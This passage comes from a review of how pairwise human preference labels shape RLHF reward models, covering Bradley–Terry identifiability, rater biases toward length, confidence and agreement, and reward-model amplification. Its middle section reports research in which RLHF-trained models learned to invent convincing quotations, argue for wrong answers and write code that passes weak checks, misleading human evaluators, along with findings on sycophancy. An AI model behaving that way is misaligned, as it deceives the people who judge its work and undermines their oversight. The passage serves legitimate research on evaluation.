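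The general proof takes one line. Choose any quality scores v and any attention levels β, and write ℓᵢⱼ for the observed log odds that answer i beats answer j. Then set:

ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)

Every pair now fits exactly. If default tendencies are all zero, the scores must agree with the majority on each pair. Any scores that do so can be made to fit by setting βᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ / (vᵢ − vⱼ), so the sizes of the gaps between scores remain unknown. Xing concludes that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. However, the proof allows attention and default tendencies to take a separate value for every pair. Assumptions that link the pairs, or evidence from outside the labels, can rule out some of the explanations.

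One kind of bias is especially hard to detect. Suppose raters have a stable taste for some format, worth bᵢ to answer i in every comparison, and constant attention β. The Bradley–Terry model then fits their choices perfectly, with scores of:

rᵢ = βRᵢ + bᵢ

Suppose three answers have true quality Rᵢ of 2, 1 and 0, attention is 1, and bullet points add 1.5 to the score of the middle answer, the only one with them. The fitted scores are then 2, 2.5 and 0. Raters pick the bulleted answer over the best one 62% of the time, and the fitted scores predict exactly that rate. Checking the predicted probabilities against new labels from the same raters therefore won't reveal that the scores rank the wrong answer first.

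### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

When attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing shows this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true quality is 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so that raters pick the better answer 60%, 60% and 88% of the time.

No set of scores can reproduce these numbers. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 2.4, but the votes give a lead of only 0.4. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best compromise under the Bradley–Terry model is a score of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's large win over C raises B's score and A's narrow win over C lowers A's, so the best answer ranks second, and would still rank second with a million votes on each pair.

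The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. In Xing's approximation for nearly even votes, with log odds in the same ratio of 1 to 1 to 5, A comes first if raters compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs. A developer can therefore change the ranking by sampling pairs differently, even if raters' judgments stay the same.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general account. They start from the finished dataset of prompts, winning answers and losing answers, without assuming that true scores exist. The Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to fit if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are statistically independent, as if they came from separate pools of good and bad answers. The score of an answer is then:

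r(x, y) = log[ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ]

The two probabilities are the chances of drawing the answer y from the winners and from the losers. An answer that is three times as common among winners gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, whether it won because of its facts or its bullet points.

If no set of scores fits the preferences, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs that raters compared. Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they altered the preferences so that no scores could fit, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6, although the scores converged about as well as before. Most of the remaining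 error came from the form of the model, so more comparisons would not remove it.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Votes have a *cyclic* component when the log odds around some loop of comparisons don't add up to zero, and no set of scores can reproduce such votes. Mixed criteria are one possible cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy and B might beat C on completeness, while C beats A on tone.

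Xing looked for cycles among language models in public votes from Chatbot Arena. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, where only sampling noise can create cycles, it averaged 2.5% and had a 0.008 probability of reaching 4.2%.

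This is good evidence against one exact score per model, but the departure is small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, because the probability rises to 0.06. Xing adds that the platform chose which models to pair, and that combining votes from many prompts and people can create cycles even if each person's attention is constant. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging is arguably hardest, but there were too few votes to be sure.

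A low cyclic share doesn't mean that voters reward quality. A stable preference for long or well-formatted answers doesn't raise the share, because a single score can fully represent that preference.

A later study of many more votes also found that a single score per model doesn't fit the data, but it casts doubt on limited attention as the reason. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between related models were more lopsided than the scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while results against other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of one model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention would have the opposite effect, because answers that are hard to tell apart should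 produce less decisive votes. But shared text might also make a comparison easier, since the voter only has to judge what differs, and similar wording and formatting did go along with more decisive votes.

Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard order, and no model moved by more than 8 points on Arena's rating scale. It is unclear whether reward models have the same problem, because they score one answer to one prompt, while the Arena score averages over many prompts. In the summarisation comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

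### Labels made under different criteria

Raters also weight the criteria differently from one another, and a single rater weights them differently under different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater was and which criterion they applied.

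Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer. The Borda count depends on how many raters prefer an answer, but not on how much it matters to them. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. If, say, 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the answer mentions the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning them is worth 1.2 units on average, but four out of five labels favor the answer that leaves them out. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

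The main experiment used Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels and one on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The combined model made a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had chosen. It scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the helpfulness model and 3.7% for the harmlessness model. It judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance, at 49.5%.

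Siththaranjan and colleagues reversed part of the damage without new labels. They trained a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range was meant to indicate conflicting criteria. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. The method doesn't recover the criterion behind each label, however. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of rater types in a dataset, and that a developer would need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

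### Separating criteria with controlled pairs

Choices between two options can still be used to measure separate criteria. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes how social scientists do this with conjoint experiments. A respondent chooses between two invented political candidates whose party, gender, education and region the researcher has set at random. Each choice is a single overall verdict, but because education varies independently of the other attributes, the researcher can estimate its effect on choices by comparing how often candidates at each level of education win.

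The same approach can help explain the raters' mistakes in the 100-pair example. Suppose raters are right only half the time on the 20 pairs where the better answer is shorter. They may be able to see the errors but give length too much weight, or they may not see the errors at all. A developer can rewrite the answers in each pair to the same length and format and ask the raters to compare them again. If accuracy rises to 75%, length was the problem. If it stays at 50%, the raters can't recognise the errors, and length was at most a tiebreaker.

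For the altitude question, the developer would keep B's page of bullet points and correct only the conclusion. If raters prefer the corrected version to the original, they know enough to judge the claim, and they chose B over A because of something else about B. If they split evenly, they don't know how boiling works, so better-controlled pairs won't be enough.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which labels reveal the effect of each feature. Every combination of features must occur in the data, which is difficult when, for example, complete answers are rarely concise. The data must also be free of hidden factors that influence both the pair of answers shown and the verdict. This condition often fails in chat products because users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like jargon more than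 other people do, so their labels can make jargon look better than it is for everyone else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard controlled experiments, with pairs assigned at random to a representative group of people, as the gold standard.

Without collecting new pairs, a developer can adjust for features that already vary in the existing ones. Chatbot Arena's "style control" does this by including differences in length and formatting in the statistical model of each vote. The adjustment works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it can separate style from substance only as well as the existing pairs allow.

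*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds controlled pairs to the training data, using a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differ mainly in one attribute that ought to matter. Because a rewrite may also accidentally change length or layout, the method adds pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If neither answer is relevant, neither should score higher for having bullet points. The tie labels come from the designers' reasoning, so they add information that raters' choices didn't contain.

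Pukdee and colleagues warn that when one answer in a pair is a revision of the other, the winner depends on the loser, and the Bradley–Terry model may no longer fit. Whoever designs the edits must also decide in advance which attributes to vary. If nobody suspects that a confident opening sentence sways raters, for example, the edits won't isolate its effect.

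## What raters reward and which errors they miss

A rater who picks the worse of two answers may have missed its errors, or may have noticed them and cared more about something else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected evidence on both possibilities by having separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same answers. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error: whether the answer was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request, or inconsistent with itself, and whether it refused a reasonable request or claimed opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have.

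The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. Raters saw two answers side by side but scored each one separately, so the findings concern overall judgments, not only choices between pairs.

### Overall scores and specific errors

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowers the overall score:

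overall score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the expected score of an answer with no marked errors. Each e is 1 if the second group marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each weight w is the expected drop in the first group's score.

Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article, also lowered the score, but by much less. Four of the ten error types had zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so this is only weak evidence that raters don't care about them.

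Refusals had the largest weight in the regression even though they were rarer than factual errors. Crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2% of answers and factual errors in about 6%, and the regression method, Lasso, shrinks the weights of rare errors the most. Noise may explain part of the difference, because random mistakes in marking an error weaken its apparent link with the score. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. It is also reasonable to penalise a refusal more than one false sentence in an otherwise useful guide, and the regression recorded only whether an error was present, not how severe it was.

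The weights also leave out any error that the second group failed to mark. For example, if nobody notices that answer B is wrong about cooking at altitude, the regression treats B as an accurate answer with a high score.

Overall impressions also influenced the marks for specific errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. An accurate guide to baking bread, given in reply to the altitude question, would be irrelevant but still true. Crowdworkers scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, and they correctly marked it as off topic and inconsistent with the request. They didn't mark it as more repetitive or more badly formatted, but they did mark more factual errors and more self-contradictions, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking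 and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters form a first impression and let it guide their judgment of each criterion.

Hosking and colleagues also found signs of influence in the other direction. Raters who checked for a list of errors gave an overall score at the end, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list. They conclude that the list drew raters' attention to the errors. That is plausible, but some of the increase would occur anyway, because when the same person marks the errors and gives the score, that person's idiosyncratic reactions affect both.

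### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In a second experiment, hidden instructions varied the style of 1,500 answers. One told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

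| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers | Inconsistencies marked by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers marked the most. If every factual error that crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. They were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

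These detection rates are rough. The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the real error rates of the three styles may not differ much. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't unbiased judges. The experiment kept only the most common mark among several crowdworkers, so an error that only one of four people noticed would usually go uncounted. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few disputed cases to explain. A confident tone seems to make people less likely to notice an error, which is different from noticing it and forgiving it.

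A third group rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68, and ratings of linguistic complexity did so at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since people may regard a good answer as more assertive. The wording of the question adds to this problem, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and calling an answer persuasive is already praise.

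The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause because the researchers chose them. Raters gave authoritative answers slightly higher overall scores than ordinary ones, and gave cautious answers the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalise refusals heavily.

Hosking and colleagues also found that, for a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models they compared. They treat this as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

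*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Chatbot Arena collects far more judgments than these experiments, from people who write their own prompts. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site estimated how much style affects the votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

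log odds of A winning = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

β is the strength of the language model that wrote each answer, with style held constant. The z terms measure how far A exceeds B in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold elements, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum, (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). A 20-token difference gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The calculation then puts all four features on a common scale so that their effects are comparable.

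In LMSYS's analysis, length had a coefficient of 0.249, which means that a lead of one unit on the common scale would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

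These effects were large enough to change the leaderboard. With style held constant, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place.

The data-labelling company Scale AI found the same preferences a year later among users of its chat platform, who compare two answers during ordinary conversations. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These raw win rates also reflect any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. In a regression that adjusts for each model's strength, longer and more heavily formatted answers still did better. Of these users, 88.6% held a degree, so a preference for long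 answers isn't limited to people with little schooling.

In Scale AI's regression, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but notes that a variable omitted from the regression could explain the link. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyzes Arena votes and reaches the opposite conclusion. Among models with similar benchmark scores, voters preferred those that don't reason at length before answering, which Caoui attributes to the slowness of the models that do. Neither analysis varied the delay experimentally.

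Tone also affects which answers raters prefer. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Neutral answers did worse than every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. *From Lists to Emojis* found that human evaluators also tend to favour answers with links and emojis.

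Raters also seem to reward substance. Caoui found that votes were strongly associated with performance on benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning against known answers. Measures of ability, including benchmark scores, accounted for an estimated 61% of the increase in value to the average user between 2024 and 2025, and 71% for coding. Style mattered more for practical advice, where tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44–47% of the increase. Complex language was usually a disadvantage there but an advantage in mathematics and coding. Formatting helped most when people were looking for information or advice, as in the altitude question, so B's bullet points may have given it a particular advantage.

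Longer answers can also be better. As LMSYS notes, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate. If answer A had explained how lower air pressure changes the boiling point, it would have been longer and more useful. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment liked longer answers up to a point, after which repetition became a problem. A statistical adjustment for length can therefore remove some credit for real quality along with the bias. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the two.

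### Hedging, agreement and citations

A rater might take the word "probably" in an answer as a sign of ignorance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this reaction in four preference datasets, one of which contained synthetic pairs. They searched the texts for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain".

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. The researchers had expected raters to reward expressions of certainty, but these were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, texts with hedges won 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty and 9% less often than plain statements. Plain statements also beat expressions of certainty. Raters therefore seem to penalise hedges without rewarding expressions of certainty.

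People may trust a plain statement as much as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on about 90% of both the plain answers and those that began with an expression of certainty, but would look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Answer B's unqualified "yes" would probably gain as much trust as a "yes" that claimed to be certain.

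However, hedged answers may lose because they are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers expressing certainty were correct, against 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knows the right answers would then reject hedged answers more often, even without disliking hedging. The counts from preference datasets don't show whether raters reject hedged answers for their errors or for the hedging itself. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer cautiously, the cautious answers had the lowest rate of factual errors by the researchers' own marks but received the lowest overall scores. Caoui also found that Arena voters strongly disliked tentative answers, after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

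Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to predict raters' choices from these features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, close to the 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

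Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the effect of agreement is modest. These estimates also depend on GPT-4's labels for which answer is more truthful or agrees more with the user.

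A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), supports a narrower version of this finding. It examined Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a user correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a preference for the answer that agrees is not evidence that raters reward flattery.

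Citations can make an answer look better supported than it is. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Such citations are harder to spot than the dead links that Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded, because the rater has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

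### Errors that survive a deliberate check

The votes and ratings above mostly came from people who could choose their own criteria. In other experiments, people evaluated answers whose correctness was already known.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. To make the false answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's beliefs, so their mistakes came from failing to recognise a false argument rather than from enjoying agreement with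 their own views.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to detect, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write tests and run the code.

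The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small language models in three settings, each with a different reward. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgments of earlier arguments, and another learned from pairwise preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, which roughly matched how the students checked code. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

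| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Mistaken judgments before training | Mistaken judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

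The rates for accepted errors cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators also approved more outputs overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test evaluators wrote.

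As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the available tests. On 160 questions randomly chosen from the original 250, the outputs became more correct, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The control suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models' errors more convincing.

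There is a serious dispute about what made those rewards imperfect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it matched the text. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the right answer in 86–88% of cases. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to be persuasive but can hardly learn to be correct. The programming setup also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

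Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena preferences, with the full passage, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings.

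In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen's group argued in reply that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a person with too little time to check a long text. The analogy is imperfect because a hurried person can still look up one quotation. The control run can't settle the dispute because it replaced a reward that lacked the passage with one based on the answer key, which changed both the available information and the human bias.

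The dispute removes much of the evidence about pairwise labels. Only the middle row of the table used a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, and Chandna and colleagues got the opposite result when they reran that setting. The programming reward involved no preference labels. The experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging a model's output after the model is trained against a flawed reward, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

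This criticism applies much less to the error rates from before training. Evaluators who had the full passage accepted 41–47% of wrong answers, and students who could run the code accepted about 30% of wrong programs. The researchers had screened and trained these evaluators and students, and paid them more for correct judgments. They judged one output at a time, so the rates don't translate directly into mistakes on pairs. But in a comparison, an error the rater misses creates the kind of hidden difference that Xing describes.

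### What helps raters find errors

More time should help, particularly with long texts. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key for the same passages without a time limit. This suggests that people can find the right answers when they have time to read, though those groups weren't reading a persuasive argument for the wrong choice.

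In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the researchers marked nearly five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did. Expertise and care probably account for much of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because the researchers knew more about the purpose of the task and may also have spent longer on it. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained and well-motivated raters, or using several raters per answer and carefully combining their judgments.

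Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could search the web but still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. Requiring raters to supply corrections may help only a little. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's annotations of emissions tables. Those who had to supply a correction were accurate 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. People with less favourable attitudes to AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes.

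Language models can also point out errors for people to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this work at OpenAI by training models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

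The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that human reviewers miss errors in real training data, although the count doesn't show how often this happens. The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

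## How reward models and policies enlarge the bias in the labels

Raters' biases towards length, polish or agreement usually look modest in the labels. They can be much stronger in a trained policy, because fitting the reward model and optimising the policy can each enlarge them.

### How a slight preference becomes a fixed ranking

Suppose the longer answer wins 55.7% of labelled pairs, and length is the only feature a reward model has learned. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the longer answer 0.23 ahead, which correctly predicts a 55.7% chance of winning. But the longer answer now has the higher score in every pair, even though raters chose it only slightly more than half the time.

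The 55.7% comes from WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments on long answers to open-ended questions. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on WebGPT and two other datasets. For each prompt, they scored eight answers and measured how closely the scores correlated with length.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs won by the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
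|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgments | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts asking for better or worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, the reward model was only six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues tracked its predictions during training and found that they stayed close to 50–50 on most pairs. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident mistakes. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from labels that were otherwise hard to predict.

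They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT this removed the positive correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned little besides length. On Stack the correlation also vanished, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. A policy trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than the standard policy and won 57% of comparisons against it. Balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the correlation remained at 0.62. The reward models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

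### Controlled pairs for five features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reward models with controlled pairs of answers for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that accidental effects of rewriting would appear in both.

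Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models scored the jargon-filled version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

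Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with being chosen. The average over the five features was −0.12 for people, a slight preference against them, and +0.36 for a reward model. Part of the difference in size is expected, because people's choices are noisy and a reward model's ranking is not, but noise can't explain the difference in sign.

A reward model's strong preference does not necessarily exaggerate what people prefer. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. In controlled pairs, the reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The answers in ordinary training pairs differ in many other ways, which may have hidden how much people like lists when everything else is equal.

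People labelled only a small part of this data, although Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the 65.5% to human annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled it from public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). Of the 81,973 pairs in the first version, ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled 59,539 (73%) and GPT-4 labelled 8,504 (10%). Human ratings decided another 7,221 (9%), but people scored each answer separately, and the preference was derived from the helpfulness scores. The remaining 6,709 pairs (8%) are listed under human annotation, but a rule chose the preferred answer, which was a refusal if the request was harmful and a compliant answer if it wasn't. The version that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied leaves out about 5,000 of ArmoRM's pairs, which barely changes these proportions.

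The 65.5% therefore mainly reflects what ArmoRM and GPT-4 favoured. ArmoRM's part of the data pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to a prompt, so any feature that raises ArmoRM's scores will tend to be more common among the preferred answers. A reward model trained on those pairs can learn the same bias and may apply it more consistently than the people whose judgments ArmoRM learned from. The experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from people, how much from ArmoRM and how much from the final fit.

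The human judgments in the comparison also have weaknesses. Crowdworkers judged four of the five features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. Vagueness was one of the two features with the most disagreement.

Reward models favoured the version that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did, so they did not overrate every feature. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the answers directly, these models picked the agreeing version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use such models as raters may add a bias that human labels would not contain.

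### A repair with added counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original label. A losing answer with added jargon should still lose, so these pairs teach the reward model that jargon doesn't make an answer better. The researchers used only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, and mixed in 250 ordinary pairs for structure and jargon.

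Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The improvement came almost entirely from two features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
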